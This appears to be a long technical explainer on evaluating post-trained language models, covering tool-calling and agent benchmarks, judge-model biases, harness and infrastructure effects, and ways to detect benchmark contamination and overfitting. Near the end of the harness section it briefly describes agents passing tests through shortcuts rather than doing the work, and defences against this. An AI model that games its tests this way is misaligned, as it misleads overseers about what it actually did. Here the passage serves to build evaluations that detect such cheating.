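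OpenAI's two newer tests make retrieval itself harder. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which a user has asked for several similar pieces of writing, such as poems about tapirs, and must reproduce one of them, such as the second tapir poem. Every tapir poem matches the words of the request, so the model has to keep track of their order. In GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of connections between points in a network and must return all the points a certain number of steps from a given point. Which connections matter at the second step depends on the result of the first, so a single search through the text isn't enough.

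### Calling tools

A model uses a tool by writing the name of a function and its input values. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models write these calls correctly. In a simple case, the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5, and the model has a function for calculating triangle areas. A program checks that the model picked the right function and filled in the right numbers. Some cases offer only irrelevant functions, and the correct response is to make no call. Version 3, which Hugging Face used, added multi-turn conversations, in which the grader runs the calls and inspects the result.

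A model can write perfect tool calls and still be a poor customer service agent. Yao and colleagues built tau-bench in 2024 to test the whole conversation. As Brand explains in the talk *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, one model plays the service agent and another plays the customer. The agent uses tools to read and change a database, and it must follow a written policy. For example, one airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the agent has to refuse even if a customer with such a ticket insists on another flight. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

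This grading method accepts many different conversations that reach the same correct result. It can also count the simulated customer's mistakes against the agent, because the customer is a language model that sometimes departs from its script.

Customer service has to work every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all of $k$ attempts succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

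$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Its ordinary success rate is 75%. For $k=4$, there are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to pick four attempts, and $\binom{6}{4}=15$ of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. By contrast, pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts must include a success. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%.

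Later versions use harder settings. In the telecom part of tau²-bench, the customer must also take actions, such as changing a phone setting, so the agent has to give usable directions. This part has since become too easy for frontier models, and Artificial Analysis now lists both tau²-Bench Telecom and its banking successor among its legacy evaluations. Both may still distinguish between checkpoints of a small model.

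Tool tests are also easy to train for. Brand describes how Prime Intellect, an AI company, used a program to generate more than 4,000 tool-calling tasks and trained a model on them. The model's scores rose on benchmarks such as tau-bench and BFCL. It may have become better at using tools, but the training tasks resemble the tests closely enough that a team should confirm the improvement with the tools its own users will have.

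### Judging open-ended chat

One question in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. Many answers would be good, so a program can't grade an answer by comparing it with a key. Instead, for each instruction, a judge model reads the tested model's answer and one from a fixed baseline model, and picks the better one. The score is the tested model's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins.

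Arena-Hard works similarly, using 500 difficult prompts chosen from questions people asked in Chatbot Arena. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two candidate answers on a five-step scale, once in each order.

MixEval scores models against known answers, so it doesn't rely on subjective judgements of their responses. Ni and colleagues collected real questions from the web and matched them with similar questions from existing benchmarks that have known answers. In 2024 MixEval's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. It can show that a model correctly answers the kinds of questions people ask, but it provides little information about tone or how the model handles a conversation.

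Model judges are cheap and fairly accurate. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also documented several biases:

- *Position.* The judge may favour an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Running both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes much of this effect.
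- *Length.* Judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing.
- *Self-preference.* A judge may favour answers written by itself, or by models like it. This matters to a team that trains on a model's answers and then uses the same model as judge.
- *Limited ability.* A judge can accept a wrong solution to a mathematics problem that it could have solved on its own, because the answer in front of it is misleading.

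Length bias is especially awkward in post-training. Preference optimisation often makes answers longer, so the win rate can rise without any improvement in content. Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for this in 2024 with a regression. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big),$$

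where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first difference, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, represents the general quality of the two models. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and average the remaining probabilities over all instructions.

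Suppose two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. Since $\tanh 1$ is about 0.76, the model with longer answers wins about 68% of comparisons. Without the length term, its win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling one model to be concise or verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, which have their own biases.

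Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the length correction can discount that too. It also doesn't adjust for other features that may please a judge, such as headings or flattery. Tracking average answer length alongside the raw and corrected win rates is therefore sensible. If the raw rate rises by ten points and the corrected rate by one, the training has mostly made the model wordier.

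### Whole pieces of work

The most ambitious integrated tests give the model a job and grade what it delivers. Three of them differ a lot in where the jobs come from and who grades them:

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the model delivers | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Volunteers and companies write new tasks | Programs, data and working systems | A test program |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals write tasks from their jobs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Professionals who compare it with a human's work |
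| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers sell projects they have completed | Designs, videos, 3D models, reports | Three people for every project |

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task: a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. The agent can install software, write code, run it, and try again, and the tests check only the result.

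Terminal-Bench is the most practical of the three for a team with many checkpoints because its automatic tests make it easier to grade. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine work. The objection is reasonable, and it makes sense for anyone training a coding assistant to test it on ordinary jobs too.

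Terminal-Bench scores have risen quickly, and its developers have revised it in response. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% on version 2.1 by October 2026. Version 3.0 was much harder and better at telling strong models apart. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, and that its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. On version 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to gmagazine.

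GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in sectors that contribute heavily to the American economy. One task for manufacturing engineers is to design a jig for reeling cable in and out during the final test of a mining vehicle, and to present the design. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on newer models.

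Mazeika and colleagues credit GDPval with showing that models are near human level on some tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search, but they argue that it doesn't measure whether a model can complete a project from end to end. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. A post-training team also has reason to choose occupations by what its own users do, since a team whose users are mostly accountants doesn't help them by improving its model at nursing paperwork.

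Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The projects include architecture, game development, animation and audio production, so the index is much less concentrated on software and writing than most agent benchmarks. The researchers published only ten projects to keep the rest out of training data.

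For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all of the work was clearly unacceptable and therefore easy to reject. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

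In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's automation rate as 41.3%, or about 99 projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

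An automation rate near zero can't guide training, because when agents complete only two to six projects, as they did in 2025, a better checkpoint may not complete even one more. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare two agents' work and say which was closer to acceptable. They used these judgments to calculate *Elo* ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, even while all the automation rates were still tiny.

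### How to give credit for part of a job

Graders of long jobs have to decide how to score work that is mostly right. One option is a *rubric*, which lists what the work should contain and gives credit for each item. Epoch AI graded its staff tasks this way, and the leading models met 65% of the items on average. But Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a human had submitted it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a later test of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, in which none met the standard for employees.

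Mazeika and colleagues also tried rubrics, but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They asked evaluators for one overall judgement instead. The choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher. In Anthropic's table of results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 has a higher rubric score than Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%) but a slightly lower Elo rating (1785 against 1800), which also takes account of the quality of the analysis and presentation.

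All-or-nothing grading is another option. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis gives an agent no credit if it breaks one of the task's rules, even when it reaches the goal. This is closer to how an employer would judge the work. But it makes progress harder to notice, since a checkpoint that fixes four of five faults still scores zero. A development team can use the rubric to see what is improving and the strict score to decide whether the model is ready for the job.

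### The model and its surroundings

An agent's score also depends on the harness around the model, the time limit and the computer. An extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains, places agents in unfamiliar games and rates how efficiently they learn the rules. Lambert, citing the ARC-AGI-3 report, says that in one environment Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one. Neither score is a fair measure of the model by itself. A hand-made harness can contain a lot of its maker's understanding of the problem, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could have learned the game alone.

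Ordinary harnesses have smaller effects, but they can still change a ranking. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. When both run in Terminus 2, the harness from Terminal-Bench's developers, Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither gap is good evidence that one model is better than the other. Brand points out that developers increasingly train models inside their own harnesses, and models use the tools they were trained with better than unfamiliar ones.

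Some differences in scores between harnesses come from time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the time budget for each task, so the model could do the work in either harness but needed longer in Terminus 2.

Time limits alone can change a score substantially. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when testers made the limits three to five times longer. These figures deserve less weight than a documented experiment, because they come from a slide that Lambert credits to Brand, and Brand's talk attributes the fivefold rerun only to "someone". Brand also says that the model scored lower at a higher reasoning effort under the original limits, presumably because it ran out of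 time.

The same thing could happen during post-training. If RL trains a model to reason longer, a tight time limit can make a better checkpoint look worse. A slow connection to the model has a similar effect, since the clock keeps running while the agent waits.

Terminal-Bench's developers treat the time limit as part of the task. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they withdrew a leading entry from OpenBlock Labs, which had allowed 30 minutes for every task when most had a five-minute limit. The company resubmitted its agent with the correct limits and took first place again, so the extra time hadn't decided the ranking. Version 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and the developers say that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

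The best evidence on how computing resources affect results comes from a controlled experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the processor and memory allowances. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under strict limits, compared with 0.5% under no limits. The success rate was six percentage points higher without limits.

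The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and success rates changed no more than chance could explain. Beyond that, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. On the Bayesian network task, some models began by installing a large set of data science software. Under strict limits, this used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. Generous limits help some models more than others. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, raising the limit to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points.

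The software that runs the model also affects scores. Lambert describes three bugs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that kept the open model Kimi K2's tool-call success rate below 20%. Fixing them raised the rate to 99.9% with no change to the model. A team that saw the first figure might have spent weeks on new training data for a skill the model already had.

Safeguards can lower a score too. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, gmagazine reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. The lower score reflects the performance Fable users get, while the higher one is more useful for studying what training achieved.

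Not every disappointing score should be attributed to the harness. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared OpenAI's Codex with another harness, Triframe, using GPT-5. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) expresses doubt that even a version of GPT-5 made for Codex would more than double the length of task it could complete. A doubling would still be large, since Lambert puts the usual pace of progress at one doubling about every seven months.

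To compare checkpoints, the team should run them all with the same harness, time limits, hardware and serving software, and record those settings. Before release, it should also run the best candidates in the harness that users will have. If a gain appears only in the harness used for training, the model may have improved more at using that harness's tools than at the work.

Agents also sometimes pass a test by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work it should measure. Lambert recommends removing any access the task doesn't strictly need and running the final tests in a separate environment. Terminal-Bench has graded work in separate containers since version 3.0, and its reviewers run a deliberately cheating agent on new tasks to find weaknesses before publication. A second model can monitor the agent, at extra cost. Teams also need to read transcripts, especially when a score jumps unexpectedly,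 because the grader records a pass whether the agent did the work or took a shortcut.

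## How can a suite detect overfitting to its own benchmarks?

A model has *overfitted* to a benchmark when its score there has risen by more than its ability on similar new tasks. The benchmark alone can't reveal this, since a memorised answer earns the same mark as one the model worked out. Three separate failures lead to overfitting, and each needs its own test:

| Failure | Example | Tests that expose it |
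|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised test questions | A set of coding exercises used for training contains HumanEval problems | Search the training data, ask the model to complete half a question, use questions newer than the data |
| The model has learned a narrow question format | It solves a word problem but fails when the problem includes an irrelevant number | Alter the questions and compare scores |
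| The team has tuned its recipe to the benchmarks it watches | It keeps a dataset because the IFEval score rose | Use benchmarks that nobody looked at during development |

The fixes also differ. A team can delete leaked questions from its data and train on more varied problems, but if it has tuned its recipe to its benchmarks, it has to revisit the decisions that shaped the recipe.

### Searching the training data for test questions

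Test questions often get into post-training data by accident. People try benchmark questions on chatbots, researchers publish the conversations, and other teams train on them. The usual way to find such questions is *n-gram matching*, a search for runs of $n$ consecutive tokens that occur in both a test question and a training example.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used runs of eight tokens to check their data. Their rule has three steps:

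1. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training example.
2. The question overlaps with the example if more than half of its tokens match.
3. A dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

Suppose a test question has 20 tokens, and a training example repeats 12 of them in a row. Each of those 12 tokens is part of an eight-token run that appears in both texts, so 60% of the question matches and the rule flags it.

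They compared only the prompts, because developers often have a language model rewrite the answers in such datasets. The results for well-known open datasets were bad:

| Training dataset | Benchmark | Share of the benchmark's questions that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
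| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

The first row means that about 116 of HumanEval's 164 problems had a close match in a single popular dataset. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, also overlapped with 17.7% of HumanEval, 10.3% of MMLU and 8.9% of GSM8K, so training on it would have affected several benchmarks in a suite at once.

Lambert and colleagues discarded every training dataset that overlapped with the benchmarks they had reserved for final evaluation. If a dataset overlapped with a benchmark used during development, they discarded the whole dataset when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching examples. The average score fell slightly after these rounds of cleaning, presumably partly because the model was no longer trained on examples that matched the benchmarks.

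N-gram matching misses paraphrases. If someone replaces every eighth word of a question, a rule that looks for matching runs of eight words finds none, even though seven-eighths of the text is unchanged. Synthetic data can cause the same problem unintentionally, because a language model that has seen a benchmark can reword its questions when generating new training problems.

Comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, can in principle find paraphrases of test questions. Lambert and colleagues tried this but found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from questions that were only similar. They preferred n-gram matching, which also caught word problems that differed from test questions only in their numbers.

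N-gram matching is worse at catching questions with changed numbers when the question is mostly formula. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Lambert, Interconnects) gives an invented example in which a test question and a training question both begin "What is the degree of the polynomial" but contain different polynomials. The shared words make up less than half of either question, so the training question would pass the eight-token rule, even though training on thousands of such near-copies gives a model practice for the test.

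### Asking the model to complete a question

Most post-training teams start from another developer's base model and don't have its training data, so they can't search it for test questions. They can still test the model by giving it the beginning of a test question and checking whether it produces the rest.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama could complete benchmark questions from their opening words. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers $n>1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

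The next table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly after reading the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could complete the older questions but none of the newer ones, as we'd expect if the older benchmarks were in its training data.

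This test needs the second model because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly. A low completion rate doesn't prove that the data is clean. A model may remember how to solve a question it can't recite, and the test wouldn't detect practice on questions with changed numbers.

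### A random reward that raised mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed the practical danger of an old benchmark by training models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In one version, they scored answers by coin flip instead of with a program that checks correctness.

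Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved under every reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting something in a typeset box | 13.8 |

A team that tracked only this model on this benchmark could easily have announced that its new reward worked. The same rewards usually either had no effect on the performance of Llama and OLMo models or made it worse.

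Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Shao and colleagues' explanation involves *clipping*, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1, so the upper limit never restrains it. Rewards assigned by coin flip favour no answer on average, but clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model's existing habits can grow stronger.

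Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers but only 28.0% of the rest. After training with unrelated rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the consistent gain from training disappeared, and scores in separate runs rose or fell by chance. The first version of their paper, in June 2025, left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision made clipping the main explanation.

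Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination. They reason that if Qwen's mathematical strength were enough to explain the gains, random rewards should also help on problems it had never seen. To test this, they trained Qwen on arithmetic expressions that they had generated by program from random numbers and operations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

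This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gain on MATH-500, because long calculations differ from competition problems in ways besides being new. For example, writing code that the model can't run may not help much with long calculations. Wu and colleagues also found a simpler problem with the baseline. The chat template, the standard markers placed around a prompt, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model back to the score it had without the template.

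*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers the third explanation, attributing the gains from random rewards to the strength of the starting model. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and they report gains in Llama and QwQ models too. Contamination can't easily account for the Llama result, since Llama could complete so few MATH-500 questions. But they measured progress mainly on MATH-500, so a repeat on newer questions would be more convincing.

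Work in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and argues that the training shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome, which supports the view that the training reinforces whatever behaviour the prompt elicits from the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

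The explanations are partly compatible, since recalling an answer can be a habit that training strengthens. All of them are reasons for a post-training team to run a control. If training with a coin-flip reward raises the score by 21.4 points and training with the real reward raises it by 29.1, the team can credit only about 7.7 points to the information in the real reward. Repeating the experiment on a second family of models is also worthwhile, because a gain that appears only in Qwen may depend on something peculiar to Qwen.

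### Using questions newer than the data

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data ended. *Dated question sets*, such as LiveCodeBench, therefore record when each question first appeared. A new edition of an annual contest works the same way.

The random-reward experiments show how comparing older and newer problems can help detect overfitting. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of all the models they tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest of these changes is equivalent to little more than one problem.

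Newer problems in a dated set may simply be harder than older ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination. Separating the two explanations requires a reference model whose training data ended before both the older and the newer problems appeared. Suppose a checkpoint scores 60% on the older problems and 45% on the newer ones, while the reference model scores 40% and 35%. About five points of the checkpoint's 15-point drop then probably reflect difficulty, and the remaining ten are a reason to suspect contamination. This is a rough estimate, because harder problems may not lower every model's score by the same amount.

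When checking whether a benchmark is newer than a model's training data, the relevant date is that of the newest data used at any stage of training. A base model may have no training data from after 2024, but if a team fine-tunes it on answers from a 2026 model, those answers can contain information from later questions. A benchmark is also new only to models trained on data from before its release. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but any model trained on a 2026 copy of the web may have seen its problems and solutions.

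Questions generated by a program, like the arithmetic expressions of Wu and colleagues, don't go out of date, because the team can always make more. But they only work for subjects where a program can write the question and calculate the answer.

### Altering the questions

A model that has never seen the test questions may still have learned to handle only one kind of question. A team can detect this by changing the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who has the skill.

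Take a well-known problem from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? She sells nine eggs, so the answer is $18. *GSM-Plus* (2024) alters GSM8K problems in several ways, and similar changes to Janet's problem would look like this:

| Change | Altered problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 25 eggs, of which she eats 4 and bakes with 6, at $3 each | $45 |
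| Larger numbers | 1,600 eggs, of which she eats 300 and bakes with 400 | $1,800 |
| Decimals | Each egg costs $2.50 | $22.50 |
| An extra step | She also pays $5 a day for feed; how much is left? | $13 |
| Reversed question | She makes $18 a day; what does she charge for an egg? | $2 |
| New wording | The same facts in different sentences | $18 |
| Irrelevant fact | Her neighbour's ducks lay ten eggs a day | $18 |
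| Missing fact | The problem omits how many eggs she bakes with | There isn't enough information |

*GSM-Plus* tested 25 models and found that their performance declined significantly, even on altered versions of questions they had solved. Prompting techniques helped only to a limited extent.

A decline like this can have causes other than overfitting. An added step makes a question harder even for a model that hasn't overfitted. A model also solves some questions by luck, and it would miss a few of those on a second attempt. The fair comparison is therefore between the altered questions and a second attempt at the originals.

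Changes that keep the problem equally hard, such as new wording or new numbers of the same size, give the clearest evidence that a model has learned a narrow format. If it solves the original but fails when the ducks are changed to hens, arithmetic isn't the cause. A model that answers $18 to the version with a missing fact may have memorised the problem, but it may also have learned from its training data that every question has an answer.

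Changing only the numbers in benchmark problems is too weak a test for overfitting. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, but stopped using the code-writing method that worked so well for it when they told the same problem as a different story.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of change to competition problems. The original method still works after a *simple perturbation*, but gives the wrong answer after a *hard perturbation*, even though the problem looks almost the same. The problem about $2^{24}$ can illustrate both. Since $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power exactly when $n$ divides 24, the quick method is to count the exponent's divisors other than 1, which gives seven.

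- In a simple version, the number is $2^{36}$. The quick method still works and gives eight.
- In a hard version, the number is $4^{36}$. The quick method again gives eight, but $4^{36}=2^{72}$, and 72 has 11 divisors greater than 1, so the correct answer is 11.

*MATH-Perturb* shows models applying a learned shortcut to hard perturbations of problems, where it no longer works. The wrong answers are better evidence of this than a lower score, which isn't enough on its own because the perturbed problems really are harder. On the $4^{36}$ problem, an answer of eight indicates that the model used the old method without checking whether it applied, and an answer of seven suggests that it remembered the answer to the original problem. Other wrong answers are more likely to be ordinary mistakes.

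The format of the prompt can matter as much as the question. Lambert and colleagues tried several MMLU prompts that all asked the model to reason before giving the letter of its answer. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 62.5% after SFT and 57.8% after DPO. With one that asked for a concise summary of the reasoning, it scored 65.6% after SFT and 68.8% after DPO. A team using only the first prompt would have concluded that DPO damaged the model's knowledge. Running a second prompt on the most important comparisons takes little extra effort and helps prevent this mistake.

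### Keeping some benchmarks out of sight

A team can overfit through its own choices even if its data is clean and its questions are varied. If it tries 50 data mixtures and keeps whichever ones raise its benchmark scores, it will keep some that help only with those benchmarks. The remedy is to divide the suite into *development benchmarks*, which the team looks at while making decisions, and *held-out benchmarks*, which it leaves alone until it has finished.

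For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues split their benchmarks into a development set and a held-out set. They listed the skills they wanted and chose different benchmarks for each set, so that a gain in a skill should appear in both. For knowledge, they used MMLU, PopQA and TruthfulQA during development and held out GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For mathematics, they held out DeepMind Mathematics, which covers 56 categories of problem.

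The held-out prompts were also designed separately. They gave plain instructions, as a user would, without the worked examples that older benchmarks often include, and the grading program accepted several ways of stating the answer. These differences make the held-out suite better at exposing a model's reliance on a narrow format, but they also make a bad result harder to interpret, because both the questions and their presentation have changed.

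Instruction following required new tests. *IFEval-OOD* (for "out of distribution") has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. For most of the constraints, the prompts combine the instruction with real user requests that were not used in training, and people checked that the two made sense together. For example, an instruction to include 23 names doesn't fit a request to paraphrase a sentence that contains none.

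The second new test, *HREF*, covers 11 everyday kinds of request, including summarising, rewriting and brainstorming. Professional writers supplied the prompts and reference answers. For most tasks, a judge model compares answers as in AlpacaEval, and for seven of these it also sees the reference answer. For fact checking and open questions, *HREF* instead measures how similar each answer is to the reference, which proved more reliable. The full procedure matched people's preferences 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time.

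### Which decisions held up

Lambert and colleagues ran the held-out suite on their saved checkpoints after development ended. This table shows how much the scores changed between the SFT checkpoint and the final model:

| Development → held-out benchmark | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| BigBenchHard → AGIEval (reasoning) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
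| MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval → BigCodeBench (code) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the later stages of training helped with new tasks about as much as with familiar ones. Mathematics was the exception, with the larger model gaining 9.3 points on MATH and practically nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues think the main cause was formatting. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the trained models kept using it where DeepMind Mathematics didn't call for it. This interfered with their reasoning and made their answers harder for the program to extract. The team had therefore partly trained its models for MATH's answer format without realising it.

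The coding results warrant caution because the team used only the 148 hard problems of BigCodeBench, so the smaller model's loss of 4.1 points is about six problems.

To judge individual decisions, Lambert and colleagues removed one kind of SFT data at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's training. The gain from a dataset is the score with it minus the score without it:

| Dataset | Gain in development average | Gain in held-out average |
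|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic "persona" data | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The decision to include mathematics data held up best, as the data added 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics. This evidence also supports keeping the real conversations, though their benefit was small.

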